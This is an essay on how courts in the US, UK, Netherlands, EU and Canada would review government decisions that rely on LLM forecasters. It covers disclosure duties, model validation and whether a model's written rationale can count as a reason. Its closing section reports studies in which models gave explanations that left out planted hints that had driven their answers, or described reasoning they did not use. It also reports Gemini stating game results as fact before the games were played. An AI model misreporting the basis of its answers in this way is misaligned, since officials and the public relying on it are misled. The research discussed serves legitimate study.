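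Courts have been stricter about models in other cases. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used a computer model to forecast how electricity companies would respond in later years. The court upheld the limits, but it said an agency using such a model must disclose the model's assumptions and data, consider public comments on them, admit uncertainty and remain responsible for the policy decision.

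A court can strike down a rule if the agency does not explain the model behind it. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) raised truck drivers' daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11, using a model of fatigue to estimate the effect on crashes. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the higher limit because the agency had not let the public comment on the model's method and had left key steps in the calculation unexplained. The ruling did not forbid an 11-hour limit, and within months the agency brought it back with a fuller explanation of its method.

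For a conventional model, the two sets of cases are reasonably compatible. A court that has seen the model's assumptions and the agency's answers to its critics has some reason to trust the number. An LLM forecaster makes that harder, because even an agency that published every step could not explain why a particular run returned 0.54. A court would have to decide whether the rest of the agency's explanation is enough.

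### What won and lost in thirty years of EPA cases

The best evidence on what courts accept comes from McGarity and Wagner, in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (2003), who reviewed three decades of legal challenges to EPA models. Their cases include these:

| Case | How the EPA used a model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Small Refiner* (1983) | To judge whether small refineries could cope with limits on lead in petrol | The EPA won. It showed that refineries without the right equipment could buy what they needed |
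| *Ohio v. EPA* (1986) | To let two power plants on Lake Erie raise their emissions by 400% | The EPA lost. It had not tested its general model of air pollution at the lakeside site |
| *McLouth Steel* (1988) | To keep a steel company's waste on the hazardous list | The EPA lost. It had never opened the model to public comment |
| *Chemical Manufacturers* (1994) | To class the chemical MDI as a high-risk air pollutant | The EPA lost. The model assumed a gas, and MDI is a solid at room temperature |
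| *Appalachian Power* (2001) | To project electricity use when setting emission limits | The EPA had to explain itself again. The model predicted a fall in use that the evidence contradicted |
| *National Wildlife Federation* (2002) | To predict bankruptcies | The EPA won, although challengers said the model was outdated and had a 15% error rate |

Courts rarely reject a model because of its error rate alone. McGarity and Wagner found that courts dismissed general complaints that a model could be more accurate, since every model simplifies. Successful challengers almost always had a specific, well-documented criticism that the EPA had answered vaguely. Once challengers showed that a model failed for a particular place, industry or substance, the agency had to provide what the courts call a "full analytical defense".

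An agency can defend an assumption with modest evidence. In 1993 the EPA lost a case because it had assumed, without factual support, that companies might dump mineral waste in municipal landfills. In 2000 it won on the same assumption after producing eyewitness reports of such dumping, even though the witnesses could not document what the waste contained.

The review is a limited guide to AI because it stops in 2003 and most of its models rest on physical theory, so a judge could at least ask whether an assumption about rivers or smoke made sense. McGarity and Wagner also found some rulings hard to reconcile with the rest, including the Lake Erie decision. In the bankruptcy case, the judges supplied justifications that the EPA had not given, which seems to conflict with *Chenery*. But the main pattern has lasted. In a 2024 case also called *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court put a smog plan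 on hold because the agency had not properly answered a comment about whether its analysis, designed for 23 states, would still hold if some of them dropped out.

An agency that uses an LLM forecaster should therefore expect its opponents to ignore the average Brier score and look for a category where the system does badly. If a fuel company documented that the system forecast fuel prices poorly, the agency could not defend those forecasts by citing the system's excellent record on elections.

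### A drug-safety rule that nobody can explain

*Machine Rulemaking* applies this law to three imaginary rules based on machine learning. In one, a model finds that companies that make short-term loans of securities are unusually likely to break the rules. The securities regulator confirms this from its enforcement records and requires more disclosure. This case is easy because the regulator can justify its rule without mentioning the model. In another, the Social Security Administration lets a model approve the strongest disability claims and move the weakest to the back of the queue.

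The drug-safety rule is the hard case. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains a model on reports of side effects and runs it on a range of hypothetical drugs. The model predicts serious harm to children from oral drugs that have a certain chemical structure and contain certain ingredients. Nobody at the FDA knows why this combination would be dangerous, and past data don't confirm the finding. But the model has done very well in tests, so the FDA requires extra testing and disclosure for any drug with all three features.

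The FDA can't explain why these drugs are dangerous, which the note calls a "first-order" reason, but it can give "second-order" facts about how it designed, trained and tested the model. The note concludes that these facts would probably satisfy the letter of the law, because an agency that built a model carefully and confirmed its accuracy hardly seems arbitrary. But the APA is also meant to make agencies rational and open, and the note gives several reasons why second-order facts may not achieve this.

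A careful design can still produce a bad model. Amazon spent years on a system for ranking job applicants and then abandoned it, partly because it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". People noticed that fault, but they might not notice if an FDA model was wrong about drugs not yet on the market. The FDA would also struggle to show that it had considered the factors Congress listed. It could feed data on every factor into the model without knowing whether a particular factor affected the output, or whether the model had inferred a forbidden factor from the other data.

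Judges would also find the evidence harder to assess. In a 2011 case about beluga whales in Alaska, the court could discuss whether the government's population model made sensible assumptions about killer whales eating belugas. A judge reviewing the FDA's model might have to decide whether its engineers chose a suitable optimisation algorithm. The note doubts that *Baltimore Gas* should help the agency here, because the FDA's expertise is in medicines, not machine learning. It adds that the court in that case deferred because the question was uncertain, and that using a complicated tool does not by itself make a question uncertain.

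The missing explanation is perhaps less damaging than it looks, since regulators approve drugs that work in trials even when nobody understands how they work. The evidence is weaker. The model's good test results must have come from real drugs, because hypothetical ones have no side effects to check, and past data offered no support for this combination. The FDA would be applying the model to cases unlike those on which it had performed well, much as the EPA did with MDI. A demand for more testing seems defensible on that basis because it would produce the missing evidence, but a ban would need much more support.

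As a remedy, the note proposes monitoring the model after the rule takes effect. Agencies could publish yearly reports on error rates and strange outputs, and people could challenge the decision to keep using a model that had deteriorated. The law already lets people petition an agency to repeal a rule, though courts review refusals very leniently. Monitoring suits LLM forecasters well because each question that resolves adds evidence of their accuracy.

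### Human deliberation or a validated tool?

A 2026 symposium on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website produced two different accounts of the legal minimum. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, argues that people must actually deliberate. It responds to a proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up under President Trump to cut spending and regulation, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal rules. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

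The APA lets agencies make rules only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and Ascher and Lewis read this as a duty that officials cannot hand over entirely to software. They add that an agency using an LLM must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs, and why it considers them reliable. This second requirement modestly extends *Costle* and *Owner-Operator*, and courts could easily adopt it.

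A duty to deliberate is harder to enforce. Courts review the explanation an agency published and seldom ask how long an official spent deliberating. *Machine Rulemaking* quotes the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who point out that the APA "has never required" anyone to "peer into the minds of government administrators". A challenger might succeed only where the haste was recorded, as with DOGE's 12 minutes. An agency that treats a forecast as one input and leaves the decision to its officials should meet this standard fairly easily. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and accept that substantial human involvement would change it.

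In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese emphasizes evidence that the tool works. He sees almost nothing in administrative law to stop an agency from relying on a well-validated AI tool, even, in theory, to help make policy. He also says that deliberately ignoring a tool known to perform better than people would almost certainly be arbitrary.

A 2000 case in the review by McGarity and Wagner gives some support to that last claim. An expert panel convened by the EPA had concluded that chloroform in drinking water did not appear harmful at low doses, but the agency kept its target at zero while it waited for further scientific review. The court set the target aside. But under *Prometheus*, an agency has no duty to commission a study, so it presumably has no duty to buy a forecaster either. The cases suggest that an agency may do without an AI forecast, but if a company submits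 one during the comment period from a model with a good record on similar questions, the agency will need to explain any disagreement with it.

### Can a hit rate validate a one-off forecast?

Coglianese argues that an agency cannot settle a one-off policy question by relying solely on a model's answer. ChatGPT will readily recommend, with reasons, that the EPA cut its ozone limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion, but the EPA could not lawfully adopt the limit on that basis alone. The agency sets only one national standard for each pollutant, he says, so nobody can validate the answer by counting how often such answers are correct.

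LLM forecasters can have a track record even though each election, flood or coup they forecast happens only once. Their Brier scores and calibration come from hundreds of different events. These measures test the forecaster's method, and the questions don't have to resemble each other closely for the test to be informative.

Another reason this approach fails for the ozone question is that the question never resolves. Nothing that happens in 2030 will show that 60 was the correct limit, because the choice depends on how much cost is worth bearing for healthier lungs. Coglianese is therefore right about policy choices, but his argument does not exclude the predictions that go into them. He himself says that agencies must forecast how each option would change outcomes. An LLM could supply some of those forecasts, and in principle the agency could defend them with a score.

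In practice the agency would face two difficulties. First, most questions in forecasting tournaments resolve within months, but a rule's effects may take a decade to appear, so a good score may not carry over. Second, the agency has to compare what would happen with and without the rule. The EPA would want to know how many people will go to hospital with asthma if the limit stays at 70, and how many if it falls to 60. Only one of those limits will take effect, so at least one of the forecasts can never resolve. A track record can support the forecast for the limit the agency chooses, but the rule's estimated benefit is the difference between the two forecasts, and no scoring system can check that directly.

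An example in Coglianese also shows why the form of an answer matters. Before two American football games on New Year's Day 2026, Google's Gemini reported the winners as if the games were over, but one of those teams lost. An agency has little use for a false statement of fact. If Gemini had instead given a probability, such as 60%, an agency could have scored it against the result and compared it with other forecasts.

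Courts may also vary how closely they review an agency's reliance on a model. Orbea and Froude's symposium paper, *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, suggests closer review where Congress left the agency broad value judgments, where AI did substantive analysis, and where rights or safety are at stake. This would partly reverse current practice, since courts tend to defer more when Congress has granted broad discretion. Courts would also review a forecast of fuel stocks under a detailed statute less closely than a forecast that effectively determines whether the agency regulates at all.

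### One ruling on AI, and many uses that no court will see

The most relevant ruling so far concerns classification, not forecasting. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) decided a challenge to the National Endowment for the Humanities' cancellation of more than 1,400 grants. A DOGE official had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked it to say, in under 120 characters, whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He did not define the term and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. The endowment's acting chairman, whose name appeared on the termination letters, did not know that anyone had used AI.

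The government argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected* quotes the judge's reply that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", so there was no distinction between the two. According to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the endowment has begun restoring the grants.

An agency that relies on an LLM forecaster should expect the same answer if it blames the software. But the judgment rests on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority, not on the plaintiffs' argument that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. It also comes from a single trial court, whose rulings do not bind other courts. What an agency must explain about an AI output therefore remains unsettled. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*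 (2026) reports warnings from former federal officials that courts may overturn actions associated with AI.

Many uses of forecasts will never reach a judge, because courts generally review only "final" agency action, which must have direct consequences for the person who sues. McGarity and Wagner explain that courts have traditionally not reviewed agencies' internal use of models, for example to set priorities or divide up resources. Even publishing a model's results may not make them reviewable. In 2002 an appeals court threw out the tobacco industry's challenge to an EPA assessment of second-hand smoke because the document had no direct legal consequences, even if other governments relied on it to restrict smoking. There are exceptions, such as a 1985 case in which a court reviewed the EPA's priority list of polluted sites because the statute set clear criteria for the list.

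An agency could thus use a poor forecaster for years to decide which factories to inspect first, and people living near the factories it skipped would have no legal claim. In rulemaking, too, a court may not learn that a forecast persuaded an official if the published explanation doesn't mention it. *Chenery* gives some protection, because a court can uphold the rule only on the reasons the agency published.

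### A rule that cites a 72% forecast

Suppose Congress has authorised the Department of Energy to require fuel suppliers in New England to hold extra heating oil in any winter when a shortage is likely. In May, an LLM forecaster used by the department estimates a 72% chance that the region's stocks will fall below 2.5 million barrels during the coming winter. Extra stocks would cost $35 million and avert $50 million of losses in a shortage, so by the cost-loss rule they are worthwhile if the chance of a shortage is above 70%. The department proposes a regulation requiring the extra stocks, and a fuel distributor objects.

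The record would need to state the exact question, including the dates and the official statistics that will settle it. The question must also assume that no rule takes effect. Otherwise the forecaster might allow for the extra stocks held under the rule and return a lower figure, which would understate the need for them. The department must also justify treating 2.5 million barrels as a "shortage" under the statute, because the forecast does not establish that.

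The department should also show how the number was produced by publishing the name and version of the system, its instructions, the sources it retrieved, the result of every run and the way the system combined them. Suppose the runs averaged 65%, and the correction described earlier, with an exponent of 1.5, raised this to 72%. The raw average is below the 70% threshold, so the case for the rule depends on the exponent, and the department must explain how the vendor chose it and let the public comment. After *Owner-Operator*, the department would have a weak defence if its contract kept the exponent secret.

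The department also has to show why this forecaster should be believed on this subject. A good average score across elections and wars would help a little, but a record of forecasting energy stocks several months ahead, or a comparison with the government's own energy forecasts, would help much more. If stocks fell below 2.5 million barrels in only six of the past 20 winters, the department must explain what raised the chance from 30% to 72%. It could begin with the system's written rationale, but that may not reflect what produced the number. Officials should check the evidence the rationale cites, such as a refinery closure, and adopt only the reasons they are willing to defend.

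If the distributor's comments show that the system has overestimated fuel shortages in the past, the department must answer that specific point. It should also say what it would do if the true chance were 65%, since even at 72% the expected gain from the $35 million rule is only $1 million, which leaves almost no room for error. Officials might go ahead anyway because they think keeping elderly people warm matters more than the $50 million figure implies. That could be a good reason if the statute allows it, but they must give it in the rule, because under *Chenery* they can't raise it for the first time in court.

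By October the 72% is five months old. In one of the EPA cases that McGarity and Wagner reviewed, the court said that an agency need not halt a rulemaking whenever new evidence appears, but must deal with the evidence in some reasonable way. Rerunning a forecast takes little effort, so the department would struggle to justify relying on the old one. If the new figure is 66%, the rule fails the department's own test, and the department must either drop the rule or give a different reason for it and invite comment on that reason.

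## What do European, British and Canadian courts require to be disclosed?

In the heating-oil example, the distributor can challenge the forecast because American rulemaking law requires the department to publish its evidence and answer comments. English law imposes no such general duty, so a minister can adopt many policies without consulting anyone, and courts mainly ask whether a procedure, once begun, was fair. European Union law gives its clearest rights to people whom a computer has scored, while Canadian courts concentrate on the reasons an official gives. None of these courts seems to have ruled on an LLM forecaster, so their cases apply to one only by analogy, though one EU ruling directly addresses machine learning.

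### *Bushell*: a forecasting method as government policy

The leading English case on government forecasts is the House of Lords' *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980). The government wanted to build two stretches of motorway near Birmingham, one of which would have cut John Bushell's farm into four. The need for them depended on how much traffic there would be 15 years later. Officials estimated this using the Red Book, a method published in 1968, which assumed that traffic on rural roads would grow at the same rate almost everywhere and level off as car ownership neared saturation. They admitted that forecasts for individual roads could be out by as much as 20%.

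A public inquiry sat for 100 days. The inspector allowed objectors to criticise the Red Book and call their own experts, but not to cross-examine the department's witnesses on the reliability of its method. After the hearings, the department replaced the Red Book with a method that predicted slower growth. Traffic counts from 1974, the year of the oil crisis, were also well below the forecast. Officials redid the calculation, and the minister approved both roads without reopening the inquiry.

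Four of the five judges found this fair. Lord Diplock reasoned that the department needed to use the same method across the country to decide which roads to build first, so the method was "an essential element in the policy". He thought Parliament was a better place to debate a national method, because a local inspector hears only the evidence that comes up at one inquiry. Lord Edmund-Davies dissented. He thought that a department could not turn factual and technical questions into policy by relying on the answers, and that objectors had a right to test the forecast by questioning the engineer who presented it.

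*Bushell* supports a secretive department less than it seems to. The objectors had read the Red Book, and Lord Diplock said fairness required the department to give them enough information to challenge its facts and arguments. He limited their questioning about the method but not their access to it. Viscount Dilhorne, who agreed with him, pointed to a new standing committee that would examine forecasting methods independently. Without such a body, the case for keeping a method out of local inquiries is much weaker. Three weeks after the judgment, Lord Avebury asked the government to give objectors a right to challenge forecasting methods, and the government declined (Hansard, 1980).

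Lord Diplock also treated civil servants' expertise as the minister's own, so the minister did not have to show objectors the advice they gave him after the inquiry. He distinguished this from advice from outside the department. AI forecasts would blur that distinction. A forecast from a vendor looks like outside advice, but if civil servants ran a freely downloadable model on the department's own computers, the department could claim the result as in-house expertise, even though objectors would have just as much need to see it.

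### *Eisai*: a model that outsiders can run

The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008). The institute, NICE, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost, was assessing Eisai's Alzheimer's drug, Aricept. The High Court's earlier judgment, *Eisai Ltd. v The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2007), describes the model at issue, an Excel spreadsheet built by academics in Southampton to estimate the cost of each extra year of good health the drug would produce. NICE generally accepted about £20,000 and rarely more than £30,000. The first estimate was £94,000. More favourable assumptions reduced it to £54,000, and limiting treatment to moderately severe cases reduced it to between £31,000 and £38,000. NICE recommended the drug only for that group.

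Because the result was so sensitive to assumptions, Eisai wanted to test its own. NICE sent a read-only copy of the model, which the company could not run with different numbers. The High Court thought that was fair, but the Court of Appeal held that NICE had to release a "fully executable" version. Without one, the judges said, companies were limited in their "ability to make an intelligent response in something that is central" to the assessment. NICE objected that this would add two or three months, but the court thought the delay mattered little in a process that had already taken years.

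NICE also argued that the model was confidential. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* (2008) quotes the court as replying that it would be "very surprising" if a model the health secretary commissioned and paid for had to stay secret from the people consulted about it. The court gave those people 42 days to examine the working version and comment. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE then accepted that it had to release executable models on request.

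The two cases can be reconciled because their facts differ. Bushell's objectors attacked a national method at a local inquiry, whereas NICE had asked companies to comment on the model in dispute and had publicly committed to transparency. Dedman and Brasted (2009), in *A model consultation?*, quote the appeal judge's remark that *Eisai* depended on applying "well established principles to the particular context". The ruling therefore helps people whom a public body has consulted, but does little for a river district whose ministry never asked anyone about its flood plan.

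### A working copy of a model on someone else's servers

NICE could email its spreadsheet, but an LLM forecaster runs on a vendor's servers and often depends on another company's model, and neither company is likely to hand over its software. The closest precedent is another case about NICE, the High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009). It concerned a model of osteoporosis treatments that used fracture-risk equations belonging to Professor John Kanis, who had supplied them on a promise of confidentiality. Even NICE's own committee never saw the model. The academic who built it said he could not release even a read-only version, because readers could have worked out the equations from the results.

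The judge held that NICE could not break the promise. But he also held that it should not normally make such promises, and could do so only if the material was important enough and it had tried hard to get permission to disclose it. After making the promise, it still had to take all reasonable steps to get permission. NICE had failed to do this. Kanis had offered to meet its chief executive to discuss releasing the equations, but the chief executive wrote letters instead. Kanis told the court that he would have shown the equations to a limited number of people who agreed to keep them confidential. The Court of Appeal's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010), a later ruling in the dispute, notes that NICE had to reconsider its decision.

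A ministry that signs a vendor's standard secrecy clause without objecting would be in a weak position under *Servier*. The best time to negotiate access for objectors or their experts is before signing, when the ministry has the most leverage.

*Eisai* protects the ability to change an input and see how the output changes. The vendor of an LLM forecaster could provide this through a test account with the same model version and instructions, and a saved copy of the documents that the original runs found. Without the saved documents, a later rerun would draw on more recent news.

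Suppose an objector reruns the June flood forecast without the outdated report of a breached embankment, and the average of the five runs falls from 0.36 to 0.315. After the correction formula is applied, the forecast falls from 30% to 24%. That is still above the ministry's 20% threshold, so the objection fails. If the relief had cost $5 million instead of $4 million, the threshold would have been 25% and the objection would have succeeded. But the original five runs ranged from 0.22 to 0.54, so a drop of 0.045 in their average could easily be chance. The objector would have to repeat the test dozens of times, and someone would have to pay for the extra runs.

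Even a good test account would offer less than Eisai received, because an objector could only observe how the system behaves, whereas a company with the spreadsheet can check each formula for mistakes. Unless the contract forbade it, the vendor could also see which weaknesses the objector was looking for. The developer might also retire the model before the case reached court.

### AERIUS: publishing without waiting for a request

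The Council of State (Raad van State), the highest Dutch administrative court, has required governments to publish a model's contents before anyone asks. In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), an environmental group challenged permits for six farms whose nitrogen emissions could damage protected nature reserves. A national programme left room for new emissions partly because it predicted that nitrogen pollution would fall anyway. Officials had to use software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen each farm would add.

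*Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) reports that anyone could use AERIUS for free online, where 190 factsheets explained its results. The court still found that AERIUS risked being a "black box" to the people affected, and held that ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind it fully, in good time and on their own initiative, so that opponents could dispute them and judges could review the permits. The factsheets did not explain, for instance, how the forecast took into account that ammonia levels in the air had stopped falling, how much economic growth it assumed, or why it expected a certain percentage of farms to close.

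Benhadi traces this duty to earlier rulings on noise models. In a 2015 case about a ring road in Groningen, the minister argued that objectors' experts could have made an appointment to see the data. The court replied that he should have supplied the data unprompted, digitally if there was too much to print. In another 2015 case, a town had set noise limits by reference to a computer model, and the court objected that nobody could work out the limits from the published plan. Benhadi adds that a commercial company owned the software needed to open such models, so residents had to buy a licence or hire an expert who had one. A rule that released flood relief whenever a named vendor's forecast passed 50% would invite the same objection.

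If a ministry used an LLM forecaster, it could publish much of what *AERIUS* requires, including the wording of the question, the instructions, the sources and the number of runs. The forecast's assumptions would be harder to disclose. The AERIUS software contained a figure for farm closures, and the court could insist on an explanation of it. An LLM asked to predict nitrogen levels may never produce such a figure. The ministry could ask the LLM for one separately, but it could not be sure that the main forecast depended on it.

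The Council of State struck down the nitrogen programme in 2019 despite the additional disclosure. It relied on a 2018 ruling by the EU Court of Justice that, under the law protecting these habitats, authorities could not count on the future benefits of conservation measures unless those benefits were certain when they assessed a project. An 80% forecast does not meet a legal requirement of near-certainty, even if it is openly documented.

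### Three EU rulings on scores and the people scored

*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022) is the EU Court's most direct statement on machine learning. An EU directive requires airlines to give passenger data to the authorities, who compare it with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme. The Court noted that when officials checked the people flagged in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were false matches. It let the directive stand but ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that if nobody can tell why an AI system flagged a passenger, that passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

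The ban rests on the word "pre-determined" in that directive, so it does not cover every public use of AI. Read literally, it might not cover an LLM forecaster either, because the forecaster's parameters stay fixed until the developer releases an update. But for the public body, an update it did not review has much the same effect as a system that rewrites its own criteria. The Court's concern about remedies is broader, because it comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and does not depend on whether a system keeps learning.

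The second case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), began when a German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the agency SCHUFA. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that the score counts as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer would have no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could deny having made a decision.

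Public bodies that buy forecasts about individuals should expect courts to apply the same reasoning to them. Suppose a vendor estimates the chance that each visa applicant will overstay, and officers refuse almost everyone above 40%. The vendor's figure may then legally count as the decision, even though an officer signs every refusal. How often officers depart from the figure would be important evidence.

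In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh the customer's rights against the company's. National law could not automatically exclude trade secrets from disclosure.

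This is close to the reasoning in *Eisai*. In both cases judges thought that people learned too little from a formula and more from seeing what happened when an input changed. A vendor can meet that demand reasonably well with an LLM forecaster by changing one fact about an applicant and rerunning the system many times. The applicant would learn, for example, that a permanent job lowers the estimate from 45% to 30%, but not why.

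### *Vavilov*: Canadian courts read the reasons

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who were Russian spies. An official cancelled his citizenship because Canadian law excludes some children of foreign government employees. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada found this unreasonable, since the official had not dealt with strong arguments that the exclusion covered only families with diplomatic immunity. The Court used the case to restate how judges review official decisions. They look for "justification, transparency and intelligibility", which means the reasons must follow a rational chain of analysis, fit the facts and the law, and respond to the main arguments. The more a decision harms someone, the better the reasons must be. Judges may not supply better reasons of their own, which is also the rule in the United States under *Chenery*.

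An official who wrote only "overstay risk 45%, application refused" would probably fail this test. But *Vavilov* doesn't necessarily require the official to disclose the forecast. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian man refused a Canadian work permit complained that immigration staff had used software called Chinook, which he described as AI. The Federal Court accepted that AI had helped assemble the material but found that an officer had made the decision. It would apply the usual test of reasonableness to that decision whether or not AI had played a part. The weakness of this approach is that software can influence an officer by leaving things out, and the written reasons may still look sound.

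The Federal Court was more demanding in *Barre* (2022). Two women had lost their refugee status after the government matched their photographs to those of Kenyan students. They suspected facial recognition, but the government cited privacy law and would not say how it had found the match. The court set the decision aside. It seems to have demanded more because the match was the main evidence against the women, who could not challenge it without knowing where it came from. Courts should treat a forecast that decides a case the same way.

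Canadian judges also review regulations for reasonableness, but less closely. In *Auer* (2024), a challenge to national rules on child support, the Supreme Court said judges should ask whether a regulation falls within the powers Parliament granted, not whether it is good policy. Regulations often come without formal reasons, so a court may have to infer the justification from background documents. If those documents omit a forecast, the court might never learn of it.

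### A forecast about everyone may give nobody a right

*Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (Jak, 2018) explains that the GDPR protects individuals when others process their personal data. A forecast of river flow need not contain personal data. If a ministry keeps its supplies in the capital because an LLM forecaster gives a 15% chance of flooding, the people downstream have no rights under *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If the ministry used the same system to estimate whether a named household would misuse a relief payment, that household could demand an explanation.

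The EU's AI Act leaves much the same gap. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also belong to one of the high-risk categories in Annex III, such as assessing claims for public benefits or the risk posed by an individual migrant. Predicting next year's total number of migrants is not one of these categories. Annex III includes safety systems for infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies, but Article 86 expressly excludes them.

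The right may not be usable yet either. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including the logging duties that matter for later audits, were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its start date of August 2026 appears to stand. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed. Courts may have to decide whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

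There is a reasonable argument for treating general policy differently, because a policy that affects a whole region can become an election issue, while a person singled out by a score has few allies. Lord Diplock made a similar point when he treated the traffic forecasts as a matter for Parliament. His argument works only if Parliament knows that the forecast exists. Anyone could buy the Red Book and criticise it, but a ministry can consult an LLM forecaster in an afternoon without leaving a public record.

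People can still challenge some general forecasts by other legal routes. In *AERIUS*, the environmental group exposed the assumptions of a national programme by challenging six farm permits. In 2006, the EU Court annulled a new system of cotton subsidies that Spain had challenged, because the EU's institutions could not show that they had considered all the relevant facts. The study of whether cotton would remain profitable had left out some labour costs, and nobody had properly examined the effect on local processing plants. But member states have a privileged right to challenge EU laws that cotton farmers lack. The people in the river district have no permit to appeal against and no government to sue on their behalf, since their own government relied on the forecast.

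## Can a model's written rationale serve as the reason for a decision?

Officials who must explain a forecast will often find that it came with a written explanation. Suppose the ministry in the flood-prone country asks an LLM forecaster whether a neighbouring country will ban rice exports before December. The system gives a probability of 70%, along with two pages about poor rains, a trade minister's speech and earlier bans. The ministry buys rice early at a high price, no ban comes, and a parliamentary committee asks the ministry for its reasons. Whether the two pages are an adequate answer depends on what the committee means by a reason.

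### Cause, evidence and the official's ground

"Reason" can mean the cause of the number, which is whatever in the system led it to return 70% and not 50%. It can also mean the evidence for the prediction, since poor rains make a ban more likely whether or not they influenced the system. Or it can mean the official's ground for acting, which is why she trusted this forecaster on this question and why 70% was high enough to justify the price. People who use forecasts don't agree on which of these they want. Nikos Kourentzes and Matthew Schneider found no consistent understanding of "explainability" among users, according to Foresight (2026), a journal for forecasting practitioners.

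Even in simple addition, a model's rationale can support its answer without describing how the model reached it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe how researchers traced a Claude model's calculation of 36 + 59. Part of the computation looked up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method justifies the answer, 95, but the model didn't use it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the more general argument that a plausible rationale shows skill at writing rationales but doesn't identify the source of a decision.

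American courts mostly need the evidence and the official's ground for the decision. An agency has to connect the facts to its choice, and under *Chenery* a court judges that choice by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Neither rule requires an account of what happened inside an adviser's head or a forecasting model. A model's rationale can therefore supply evidence, once officials have checked the facts in it, but it can't supply the ground, because the model did not decide to buy rice. The public has similar needs. Taxpayers can argue about the rainfall figures or whether 70% was enough, but they could do little with a printout of the model's internal calculations.

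What caused a forecast does matter when the law forbids a factor. If a forecast that a visa applicant will overstay depends on her religion, lawful evidence for the same conclusion does not fix the problem, and under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* people in her position are entitled to learn which procedure the system actually used. The cause also matters to anyone trying to predict when a forecaster will fail. If the 70% came mainly from a betting-market price that the system found online, the ministry cannot use it as an independent check on the market. For these purposes the rationale has to be what researchers call "faithful", meaning that it matches what drove the answer.

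### Do models' explanations match what drove their answers?

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation gives the real cause of its answer by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often picked that position on new questions. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models never mentioned the position in their explanations and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

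Those models are long obsolete. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which companies train to write out long working before they answer. The researchers added hints to exam questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or included in the metadata, and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the working acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is no reason to trust it.

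Young then tried the same six types of hint on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement of the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. This gap is more worrying for a ministry, because an official who receives a rationale without the working is probably reading the less faithful text.

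There are good objections to these tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, since any short account leaves something out. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that LLM outputs vary, so a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful. The scoring is also uncertain, because Young found that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

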